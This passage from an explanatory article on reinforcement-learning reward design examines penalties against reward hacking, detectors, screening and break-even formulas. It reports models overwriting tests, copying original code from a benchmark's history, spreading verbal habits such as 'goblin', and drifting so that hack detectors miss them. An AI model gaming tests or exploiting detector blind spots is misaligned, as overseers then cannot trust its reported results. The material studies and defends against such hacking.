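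Most participants had scored each state by how good or bad it looked. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step. Another participant noticed that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes this problem worse, because the agent risks that penalty whenever it leaves the water to look for food. A designer who scores each state separately will miss such effects.

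Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward made because the agent's behaviour revealed something new about what the task requires. Discovering an unforeseen hack would count. Adjusting a penalty until one algorithm happens to learn well is harder to defend, and the designer should at least repeat the tests after changing the algorithm or the discount factor.

Language models can now do this tuning by writing a reward function, training an agent on it and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and reports that later rounds of revision bring smaller gains, probably because they mainly adjust coefficients. Automatic tuning doesn't help if the score that guides it leaves something out. One robot trained with these methods scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons,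 enough to cause severe pain.

### When the penalty is too large

An optimal agent never incurs a penalty above the threshold, but an agent in training often does. Suppose a learner at the intersection still crashes on 30 percent of its crossings. Its average return is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 10.1, or about −2.5, so it would do better to wait and lose 1. Once it stops crossing, it also stops learning to cross. The indifference point is therefore also the success rate the agent must exceed before crossing is better than waiting. With a penalty of 1,800, that rate is 99.9 percent. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated car that received a reward equal to its speed at every step and lost 100 per collision. The car had a minimum speed, partly because it could otherwise avoid collisions by standing still.

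Large penalties can also slow learning. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) found that adding penalties made it harder for their agents to settle on a good policy. They point out that rewards are very negative while an agent is first exploring, and that the agent may have to plan across the whole environment to avoid bad regions.

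If penalties build up over time, the agent may end the episode to escape them, like the robot that drops off its shelf. Suppose the designer of the intersection task raised the penalty for each step from 0.01 to 0.2 to make the car hurry. The total penalty would then be 20 for waiting but only 12 for crashing halfway, so a car that couldn't yet cross would do better to crash. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that this happens because the state after the end of an episode implicitly has a value of 0, which is better than any negative future. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that if all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, an ideal agent that knows its environment will take such an action.

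Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, encountered what looks like the same problem with a simulated robot arm that lost reward at every step until it reached its goal. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm eventually collided every time. Designers can avoid this by letting the episode continue after a failure, as Cornelisse and colleagues did, so that the agent can still receive further penalties. Thomas and colleagues' penalty on every step after failure has the same effect.

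Hao's main experiments show another limit of large penalties. The arm had to reach past two pillars without observing their size or exact position. With only a penalty for collisions, it learned to pass 9.6 millimetres from the surface, and it hit the pillars when Hao made them wider than in training. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten runs. An arm that narrowly misses a pillar receives no penalty, however large the penalty for collisions is. Adding a penalty that began 80 millimetres from the surface and grew as the arm came closer made the arm keep 47.9 millimetres away, though its path became about 19 percent longer. It then reached its goal safely more than 88 percent of the time at every width tested, compared with less than 10 percent at the largest width without the added penalty.

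A graded penalty can also reduce failures during training, because an agent that receives a signal only when it collides has to collide many times to learn where the danger is. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) sampled states close to known dangers and set the penalty to the fraction of those states in which the agent would choose the dangerous action. Their simulated robots entered far fewer unsafe states than robots trained with only a collision signal.

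### Ranking several bad states

When some bad states are worse than others, Leahy and colleagues set each state's penalty according to how long a detour the agent should take to avoid it. An ordinary step has a small penalty. The penalty for a step through a bad region is C times larger, and the penalty for a step through one of the worst regions is C times the bad-region penalty. C must be at least the number of steps in the longest route the agent may need to avoid the bad regions. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and C is 20, the penalty is 2 for a step through a bad region and 40 for a step through one of the worst.

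| Event | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | | 0.1 |
| Step through a bad region | C × ordinary step | 2 |
| Step through a worst region | C × bad step | 40 |
| Ending the episode in a wrong place | same as a worst step | 40 |
| Ending the episode in a worst place | C × wrong ending | 800 |

A route of only ordinary steps has at most 20 of them, so its total penalty is at most 2, the same as for one bad step. A route of 20 bad steps has a total penalty of 40, the same as for one step through a worst region. The agent therefore accepts up to 20 ordinary steps to avoid one bad step, and up to 20 bad steps to avoid one step through a worst region. It also can't gain by giving up, because ending the episode in the wrong place incurs a penalty of 40 and forfeits the reward for the goal.

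The designer only needs to know the length of a route, which is usually easier to estimate than the value of a state. Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating C from experience or setting it very high, although they found that a smaller multiplier was often enough and made training faster. Each additional rank multiplies the largest penalty by C, so a long list soon causes the same problems as other oversized penalties.

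Their proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the agent doesn't discount. If a shortcut led into a worst region only 1 percent of the time, the average penalty for taking it would be 0.4, and the agent would accept a detour of no more than 4 steps to avoid it. The multiplier also accounts only for the steps an agent saves by going through a bad state, so if a hack earns extra reward, the penalty has to offset that as well.

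### Penalties that start small

Knox and colleagues propose a way to combine a strict penalty with early practice. The designer first decides how large the penalty for a collision should be, starts training with a much smaller one, and raises it to the full amount as the agent's driving improves. Leahy and colleagues did something similar in a grid world that the agent saw as images, first training it to reach its goals without penalties and then adding them. In a 3D physics simulation, they applied the penalties from the start because delaying them seemed to bring no advantage.

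A small initial penalty carries an extra danger with reward hacking. If the penalty in the toy task starts at 0.1 per lap and rises to 0.6, the agent first learns to circle and must unlearn this once the penalty passes 0.5. By then it may finish so rarely that it never discovers that finishing has become the better choice. Starting with a small penalty therefore works better for accidents caused by lack of skill than for hacks that earn the agent reward.

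Some recent work on simulated driving trains agents with many penalty sizes at once. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 1, which produces some drivers that put avoiding collisions above everything else and others that largely ignore them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights from car to car, and makes them an input to the policy so that the designer can set them after training. The designer can then compare several penalties without training a new agent for each, but only within the range used in training.

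## How does a designer find the states to penalise?

Every method for choosing the size of a penalty assumes that the designer already knows which states are bad, but finding those states is a separate problem. Even if the designer knows how large the penalty for cheating should be and has a program that recognises every known cheat, the agent may still learn a new one.

Designers miss bad states for several reasons. Sometimes nobody has thought of the hack, as with the simulated walker that hooked its legs together. A state can be harmless in itself but lead unavoidably to a hack, as when Osei's robot picks up dirt too late to deliver it. A hack can also be a pattern over a whole episode, as when the boat in CoastRunners hit the same three targets over and over, though hitting any one of them was fine. And a hack can look like real success in everything the designer records. One test task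 in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* is a grid where the agent should water tomatoes, but stepping on a sprinkler square makes dry tomatoes look watered.

### Can the list be complete?

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, and this also applies to a proxy with penalties added. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the designer could always fix the proxy by correcting the reward for every action in every state, but that amounts to writing down the true reward.

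The theorem holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state-action pair, with rewards as the weights and later visits discounted. An agent that can randomise can shift these visit counts slightly in any direction the task allows. If two reward functions weight the visits differently, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other.

In the toy task, a penalty of 0.6 per lap happens to meet the theorem's condition. Making n laps and then finishing returns 8 + 2γⁿ under the penalised proxy and 10γⁿ under the true reward, so both fall with every lap. Now add the second loop, which earns 0.9 per lap, and penalise both loops by 0.6. Finishing at once is still optimal, but the proxy again misranks some policies:

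| Policy | Penalised proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 10 | 10 |
| Five laps of the first loop, then finish | 9.55 | 7.7 |
| Three laps of the second loop, then finish | 9.43 | 8.6 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove this problem. In the example, though, a policy whose proxy return is within 0.1 of the best loses at most 0.5 of true return. A finite list of penalties can therefore make the right policy optimal without making the reward unhackable, which may be enough if training gets close to the optimum.

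The result is more hopeful if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that some simpler proxy is then unhackable, even though its ranking of the policies differs from the true reward's. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The designer can leave things out of the proxy only if together they matter no more than each thing it rewards. This result doesn't apply to a neural network that chooses actions at random with adjustable probabilities, because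 such a network isn't limited to a finite set of policies.

A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. The definition also covers behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, and training is unlikely to find such behaviour. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show which hacks an agent will learn.

### Testing a suspicious episode

A designer who has already seen bad behaviour can check whether the reward encourages it by using Knox and colleagues' comparison with a minimally edited episode. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. Osei's robot scored 23 on the proxy when it covered two patches of dirt. Without one of the rugs it would have scored 22 and its true reward would have stayed at 0, so covering dirt belongs on the list of states to penalise.

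If the edited episode has the higher return, the agent may not have learned the task yet, and a new penalty may not help. But a reward can pass this test and still tolerate too much risk. The intersection reward described earlier ranks a safe crossing above a crash, but it tolerates almost one crash in every six crossings.

The test also depends on someone noticing the behaviour. Knox and colleagues point out that a subtle loophole can limit performance without dominating it. One team they reviewed had rewarded a simulated racing car for staying near the centre of the track, and reported that it stuck to the centre instead of taking the best line. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because designers had already removed them by trial and error.

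*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a way to learn a correction to add to the proxy reward from human comparisons of episodes. A person sees pairs of episodes, one from the trained policy and one from a reference policy, and picks the better one. The reference policy can be quite poor. Where the proxy already ranks a pair the way the person does, the training objective keeps the correction close to zero. Where the rankings differ, it favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising the reward of the better one. The result is close to a learned list of penalties, and correcting only a few transitions may be enough.

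In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and tomato watering, this method matched or beat every alternative tested with the same number of comparisons. But the people making the comparisons were simulated too, and their choices came from the true reward, so in the tomato task those choices reflected which tomatoes were actually dry. A real person who saw only the misleading picture might choose the wrong episode.

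### States that lead to a hack

Once the designer has named a bad state, they can work backwards to find the states that lead to it unavoidably. They mark the bad state, then mark every state in which all available actions lead to a marked state, and repeat this until there is nothing left to mark. For example, they would mark the state in which Osei's robot is carrying dirt and needs six more steps to deliver it but has only five left. The designer then penalises the action that first takes the robot into a marked state.

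This procedure requires a reliable model of what each action does. If outcomes are random, the designer also has to decide how likely hacking must be for a state to count as bad. Missing these states matters less than missing others, because an optimal agent avoids the states leading to the final bad state, even if they are not on the list, when the penalty on that final state is above the threshold p*. However, a penalty applied earlier can be smaller.

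### Patterns, and hacks that look like success

A reward in an MDP depends on the current state and action, so it cannot penalise a pattern of behaviour over time unless the state includes some memory of the past. The designer has to recognise the pattern before they can add the memory needed to penalise it. For the boat race, they could add a count of how often the boat has hit each target, and then penalise the second hit on the same one.

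Comparing episodes makes hacks easier to recognise. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built 517 artificial coding sessions, about half of them containing hacks. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent at recognising hacks when given one session at a time and 63 percent when given several together. The score combines missed hacks and false alarms. All the models were worse at recognising hacks that depend on what the code means than those visible in its form.

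To find a hack that looks like success, the designer needs a measurement that the reward does not use. In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from a set of tests, which may accept a wrong solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 sessions from the data used to train a coding model, comparing each solution with the real fix on cases described in the task. In 19.4 percent of the sessions, the solution had passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix.

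### Looking for hacks that nobody has foreseen

Designers can do some of this search before training. Knox and colleagues advise them to list the outcomes they care about and check that the reward measures each one, because outcomes it leaves out do not affect the reward. A car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may accelerate and brake harshly. Designers can also try to pass their own tests with wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that one such attempt per task succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a collection of software problems, and on 9 of 112 in another collection. A failed attempt gives designers less information than a successful one, because a long training run includes far more than one attempt.

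After some agents have run, a person can look for behaviour that is more common in one group than in others. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that summarises every action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group has more actions than the others. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions are misbehaviour, so the tool needs no list of known failures.

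The tool exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The project's history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggestions found the first confirmed hack after checking 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. An AI judge was less helpful with a similar exploit, calling reading the project's history "a routine investigation step" until Zhong and colleagues showed it a report explaining the problem.

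The tool highlights differences between agents, so it misses a hack that all of them use equally often. It works best when the designer has a comparison group that is unlikely to hack, such as a weaker model or the same model before training.

### Inverse reward design

An agent can also be cautious about situations its designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environment the designer had in mind. Let w* be the weights of the true reward on features such as the type of terrain, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ the training environment. They assume that

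P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃]),

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Designers are thus more likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the proxy.

Suppose a robot trains on a map of grass and dirt and later encounters lava. The proxy reward gives lava a weight of 0, but any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the proxy provides no evidence about lava. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the target adds 10. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes six steps and avoids lava. With a lava weight of 0, the direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 4. If the weight could equally well be −5, 0 or 5, the average is still 0, so a robot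 that maximises average reward still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. With a weight of −5, the direct route scores 1, so the robot takes the detour, which still scores 4.

The designer doesn't need to name lava, but has to allow for weights negative enough to make the robot avoid the direct route. If −1 were the lowest possible weight, the direct route would be worth 5 even in the worst case, and the robot would take it.

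In simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a form of reward hacking with two sensors that agreed during training. In the test, one sensor classified some cells as the target while the other classified them as grass. The literal robot went to these cells, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. However, the cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. The method also requires solving many planning problems, and it can fail if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

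A more basic limit is that inverse reward design assumes the proxy works well in training. In the toy task, circling is already optimal during training, so the method would treat it as evidence that the designer wants laps. Inverse reward design can protect against hacks that first become possible in a new environment, but it tends to treat hacks already present in training as intended behaviour.

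### Updating the list during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method that changes the list while the agent learns. It is for language models whose reward comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Such rewards are useful where no program can check the answer, but the language model often learns habits that raise the score without improving the response.

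The language model in training writes 16 responses to each prompt. Every five training steps, another language model, the proposer, reads 32 of the latest responses, two from each of 16 prompts. Each response comes with its score and a label showing whether it beat the average for its prompt. The proposer looks for flaws in the high-scoring responses and proposes penalties for them. A new penalty needs examples from at least two prompts and must not overlap with an existing one, and each round adds at most one. A smaller model then checks every new response against the whole list, and the response loses 0.5 for each penalty it triggers. A penalty is removed from the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it, and can return if the proposer finds the behaviour again.

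Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling replies and short stories, training for 200 steps. They measured quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Average over steps 150–200 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
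| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

By contrast, the reward model's scores late in training were higher without Dynalize, at 1.00 against 0.92 for counselling and 12.19 against 10.93 for stories. The proposer also judged both benchmarks, so it could have favoured responses that avoided its own penalties, but two other judges gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead in counselling.

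Many of the habits were harmless in a single response. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". Penalising individual replies can limit such a habit, but it also penalises the occasional reply where "Okay" is a natural opening. Under Dynalize, this opening at first spread as it had without penalties, and began to decline only after a penalty explicitly covered it.

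Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. To its original training set of roughly 30,000 examples, they added about 15,000 pairs, each matching a good response with one that showed a penalised habit. When they trained the counselling model on the new reward, quality again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Dynalize still ended with higher quality, and most of the penalties it found were new. Correcting the known hacks had left others that the model could learn, which is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

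Dynalize can only discover hacks that the model has already produced and that appear in the small sample the proposer reads. *SimHack* (2026) instead predicts, before the main training run, when at least half of a model's answers will be hacks. It learns from a few earlier runs how training strengthens or weakens different categories of behaviour. Designers can use the predictions to remove risky prompts, and later runs confirmed that this delayed hacking. But the categories have to exist already, so the method can only forecast when known kinds of hack will spread.

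### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that the company traced only after it had reached users. After GPT-5.1 launched, complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar led staff to check its verbal habits, and they found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. One goblin in an answer could be charming, and the increase did not look alarming at the time.

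The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not, much as in the loophole test. A reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets checked.

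The habit had also spread to places where that reward never applied. As mentions of the creatures rose under the Nerdy personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar effect on a smaller scale. An agent that earned 0.02 for each message learned to send duplicates, then began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A designer who searches only where the reward applies can therefore miss part of the behaviour.

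OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured mentions of goblins, rather than adding a penalty for them. It also withdrew the Nerdy personality and filtered creature words out of the training data. Choosing which words to filter took judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to belong to the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creature words.

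## What happens when a fallible detector decides which behaviour is penalised?

Detectors of hacks in a language model's answers make mistakes. The detection rate d is the share of hacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of honest behaviour that it flags. A missed hack keeps its full reward, and a false alarm reduces the reward for honest work, so both mistakes raise the penalty the designer needs.

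### The break-even penalty

Suppose that passing the tests earns R, that a hack always passes, and that honest work passes with probability q. The designer subtracts a penalty P from every flagged answer. A hack then earns R − dP on average, while honest work earns qR − fP. Honest work pays better only if

P > (1 − q)R / (d − f).

The numerator is the gain from hacking without a penalty. The denominator is how much more often the detector flags a hack than honest work. If it flags both equally often, no penalty deters hacking, even if the detector catches every hack by flagging every answer. The formula also applies to penalties that a method such as Dynalize adds during training, because a model still has to judge which responses trigger them.

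In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, a hack or a correct honest solution earns a reward R of 3.0. If a detector flags 90 percent of hacks and 10 percent of honest answers, and the model solves 35 percent of its problems honestly, the penalty must exceed 0.65 × 3.0 / 0.8, or about 2.4, for honest work to earn more than hacking. Wong and colleagues used a penalty of 3.0. Every program that compiles also earns 0.5, so a hack earns 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average and honest work earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25, which match the figures they give. If the model solved only 20 percent of the problems, the break-even penalty would be 3.0, and hacking and honest work would both earn 0.8.

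A penalty that is large enough on average across all problems can be too small for the hardest ones. In this task the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the 16, so hacks compete with honest answers to the same problem. If the model never solves that problem honestly, q is 0 and the break-even penalty rises to 3.75. With a penalty of 3.0, a hack still earns 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earns 0.2. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would have to exceed 3.0 rather than 2.5, because a hack earns 3.0 for passing on top of the 0.5 that an honest failure also earns for compiling.

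*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study of the same task by the same researchers, describes a run that failed in this way. The penalty was 3.0 and the detector was right 90 percent of the time. About 50 steps into training, the detector missed a few hacks, which earned the full reward, and training reinforced them. By step 100, about a fifth of the answers were hacks. Hacks earned 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure that the detector did not flag. A penalty of 4.0 would have cut the average for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have taken more reward from honest answers that the detector flagged by mistake.

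### How real detectors perform

In their 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, ten times in each set-up, changing the order of the problems each time. They tested two kinds of detector. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge is a larger language model that reads and scores the answer. Neither had information about the specific hack. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on deceptive answers from other tasks and gave the judge only a general description of reward hacking. They also simulated less accurate detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels.

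The table applies the formula to a model that solves 35 percent of the problems, using the error rates measured on sample answers before training.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90 percent accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70 percent accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Simulated, 50 percent accurate | 50% | 50% | none works |
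| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 4% | 3.1 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4% | 3.1 |
| Probe, usual threshold | 51% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 88% | 40% | 4.0 |

With the usual probe or the Qwen3 235B judge, a penalty of 3.0 is below the break-even point, and most runs with either detector ended in hacking. Compared with before training, the model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge and slightly fewer after training against the probe.

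But the formula doesn't explain all of the results. The simulated detector with 70 percent accuracy needs a larger penalty than either of these two, yet it prevented hacking and preserved performance at least as well as they did. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B have the same break-even penalty, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained against Qwen3 235B.

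The likely reason is that a detector's error rates change as the model learns. Real detectors make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so training can favour the hacks they miss, whereas random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. If a judge's detection rate fell from 67 to 30 percent while its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the break-even penalty would rise from 3.1 to 7.4. In the first three runs against the Qwen3 235B judge, its accuracy dropped by 43 percent. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had looked similar beforehand.

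A second detector may not reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues gave the answers from those three runs to three judges that had not been used in training, and the judges' accuracy dropped by 30 to 34 percent. To check whether a penalty is still large enough, a designer therefore needs reliable labels for some of the current model's answers, for example from hidden tests.

### Penalties no larger than the reward

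Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, varied the weight of the penalty more widely. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could pass the visible tests without solving the problem, for example by printing the expected outputs. The model rarely took such shortcuts on its own, so they gave it a prompt that allowed shortcuts. Passing earned a reward of 1. A detector gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the penalty was that score multiplied by a weight.

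HackTrace, one of the two detectors compared, reads activations that the model computes anyway while it writes its code. The other, a self-report probe, runs the model again on a question about whether it answered truthfully, and reads the activations from that run. The table shows the share of passing answers on 60 new problems that were cheats, averaged over the first 120 steps of training. Honest passes, as a share of all attempts, are in brackets.

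| Weight | HackTrace penalty | Self-report penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% (8%) | 82% (8%) |
| 0.5 | 81% (10%) | 53% (17%) |
| 1 | 30% (23%) | 39% (21%) |
| 10 | 3% (27%) | 4% (29%) |

Some of the training problems had faulty visible tests that only a shortcut could pass, so q was 0 for those problems. When scores are graded, the average scores of hacks and honest answers replace d and f. At a weight of 0.5, HackTrace gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so cheating passes still earned 0.56, while failed attempts earned −0.08. The break-even weight from these scores is 1 / (0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4. For the self-report probe, it is about 1.9.

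For any detector, d − f cannot exceed 1, so a penalty no larger than the reward for passing can never give hacking a lower reward than an honest failure. In separate runs where all the visible tests were correct, a penalty weight of 2 reduced cheating from 85 percent of passes to 2 percent with HackTrace and 16 percent with the self-report probe.

At a weight of 0.5, the self-report probe prevented more cheating than HackTrace even though it gave cheating answers lower scores, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. When they continued some of the runs at a weight of 1, cheating disappeared under the HackTrace penalty by steps 260 to 360, but still made up 51 percent of passes under the self-report penalty. A weight below break-even can thus prevent cheating by luck, because a model that rarely tries a shortcut may never learn that it earns more reward despite the penalty.

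Wong and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the penalty's weight. They tried penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0, and the lightest didn't reduce hacking. Only 6.0 is above the break-even penalty for their usual probe, which is 4.7.

### When the penalty makes giving up pay best

A model can also hand in an empty or trivial answer that neither passes nor cheats. If the detector never flags such answers, honest work pays better than giving up only when qR exceeds fP. This sets an upper limit on the penalty:

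P < qR / f.

With R = 3, q = 0.35, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, honest work is the best choice only if the penalty is between 2.4 and 10.5. This range narrows on harder problems and vanishes when q falls to f/d. With the 90 percent accurate detector, a suitable penalty exists only if the model solves the problem in more than 11 percent of its attempts. The minimum is 19 percent for the usual probe and 45 percent for the probe with the lower threshold. The corresponding constraint, a cap on the share of flagged answers, also has to allow for false alarms.

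In both studies, some models stopped trying. Wong and colleagues made one version of the penalty proportional to the probe's score, so even mildly suspicious answers lost some reward. With a maximum penalty of 6.0, the average penalty early in training was almost as large as the reward for passing, and in 40 percent of runs the model ended up giving only incorrect answers. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of the project's 670 runs.

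Jiang and colleagues saw a slower decline with the self-report probe at a weight of 10. They continued ten runs to 360 steps:

| Step | Honest passes | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18% | 41% |
| 240 | 7% | 74% |
| 360 | 2% | 90% |

The probe's penalty on honest passing answers averaged 1.99, about twice the reward for passing, even though the probe gave only 2.9 percent of these answers a score of 0.5 or more late in the first 120 steps. A designer using a graded penalty has to check the average score of honest work, because many small scores multiplied by a large weight can do more harm than a few outright false alarms. The HackTrace penalty on the same kind of answer averaged only 0.05, and honest passes were still at 22 percent after 360 steps.

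Better labels largely solved the problem. Some failed shortcuts had been labelled as honest work in the original training data for the self-report probe. After Jiang and colleagues corrected these labels and retrained the probe, honest passes averaged 26 percent over steps 260 to 360.

### Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them

Screening removes flagged answers from training, so they are neither reinforced nor discouraged. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, and an honest answer flagged by mistake has no influence on training but isn't penalised. OpenAI's filter for creature words worked similarly.

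However, a hack that the detector misses still earns R, while honest work earns qR on average, so training favours the hacks that remain. A detector that catches 90 percent of hacks leaves a tenth as many to reinforce, but no detector setting makes hacking the worse choice. Screening also leaves the model fewer answers to learn from. In one run of *Steering RL Training*, the detector removed more than half of the answers, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the rest.

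Even perfect labels may not be enough. Wong and colleagues screened out every successful hack in ten runs, and hacking still took over in four of them. They labelled an answer a hack only if it passed the test function the model had written and failed the real tests. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, as did answers that overwrote them unsuccessfully, and nothing discouraged the model from overwriting tests.

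A detector should therefore flag attempts at hacking as well as successes. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to flag attempts and others to flag only successful hacks, using problems where the model could edit the tests. They then measured how often each detector scored a shortcut attempt higher than an honest answer to the same problem. Detectors trained on attempts did so 96 to nearly 100 percent of the time. Those trained only on successful hacks did so 13 to 65 percent of the time, and most were worse than chance.

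### Why the earlier study found penalties more effective

Penalties look much more effective in *Steering RL Training* than in the later study. The rate of hacking after training exceeded 20 percent in only one run with penalties, compared with four runs with screening. A penalty based on a probe eliminated hacking in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80 percent accurate during training. In the later study, penalties based on a probe usually failed.

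The most important difference is probably what the detectors had learned to recognise. In the earlier study, the researchers trained the probe on examples of the hack itself, written by models that had already learned it, and mentioned overwriting the test function in the judge's instructions. In 2026, they deliberately withheld this information. When they did train a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, it again suppressed hacking, both when they repeated those runs and when they reordered the problems. With the new order, though, its scores became less reliable during training.

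The earlier runs also lasted only 200 steps, compared with 400 in the later ones, and there were only three in each set-up. Screening with perfect labels appeared to work in 2025, with hacking at 0.9 percent after training. But if four in ten such runs fail, as they did in 2026, three runs will all succeed by chance about one time in five. The 2025 researchers warned that a single run would often have misled them.

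In the earlier study, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties at the same detector accuracy. A penalty applies to the whole answer, so after a false alarm the model may learn to avoid good parts of a program. In the later study, screening also prevented the drift in the probe's scores, although some runs still ended in hacking, and it brought no benefit with judges. Wong and colleagues recommend using screening with probes and a more capable model as the judge.

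### Easier problems and other kinds of hack

Raising q also lowers the break-even penalty. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, from which the untrained model could solve 20, 38 and 49 percent of the problems. With the Qwen3 235B judge, the break-even penalties for these sets are 3.8, 2.9 and 2.4. A penalty of 3.0 is therefore too small for the hardest set but large enough for the other two, as long as the judge stays as accurate as it was at the start.

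Fewer runs ended in hacking on the easier sets, with or without a detector. Without one, the share fell from all runs on the hardest set to 60 percent on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, and training on the easiest set for 800 steps instead of 400 made little difference. Without a penalty, hacking never earns less than honest work. But when most honest answers pass, a hack's reward differs less from the rewards for other answers to the same problem, so the model may never learn to hack.

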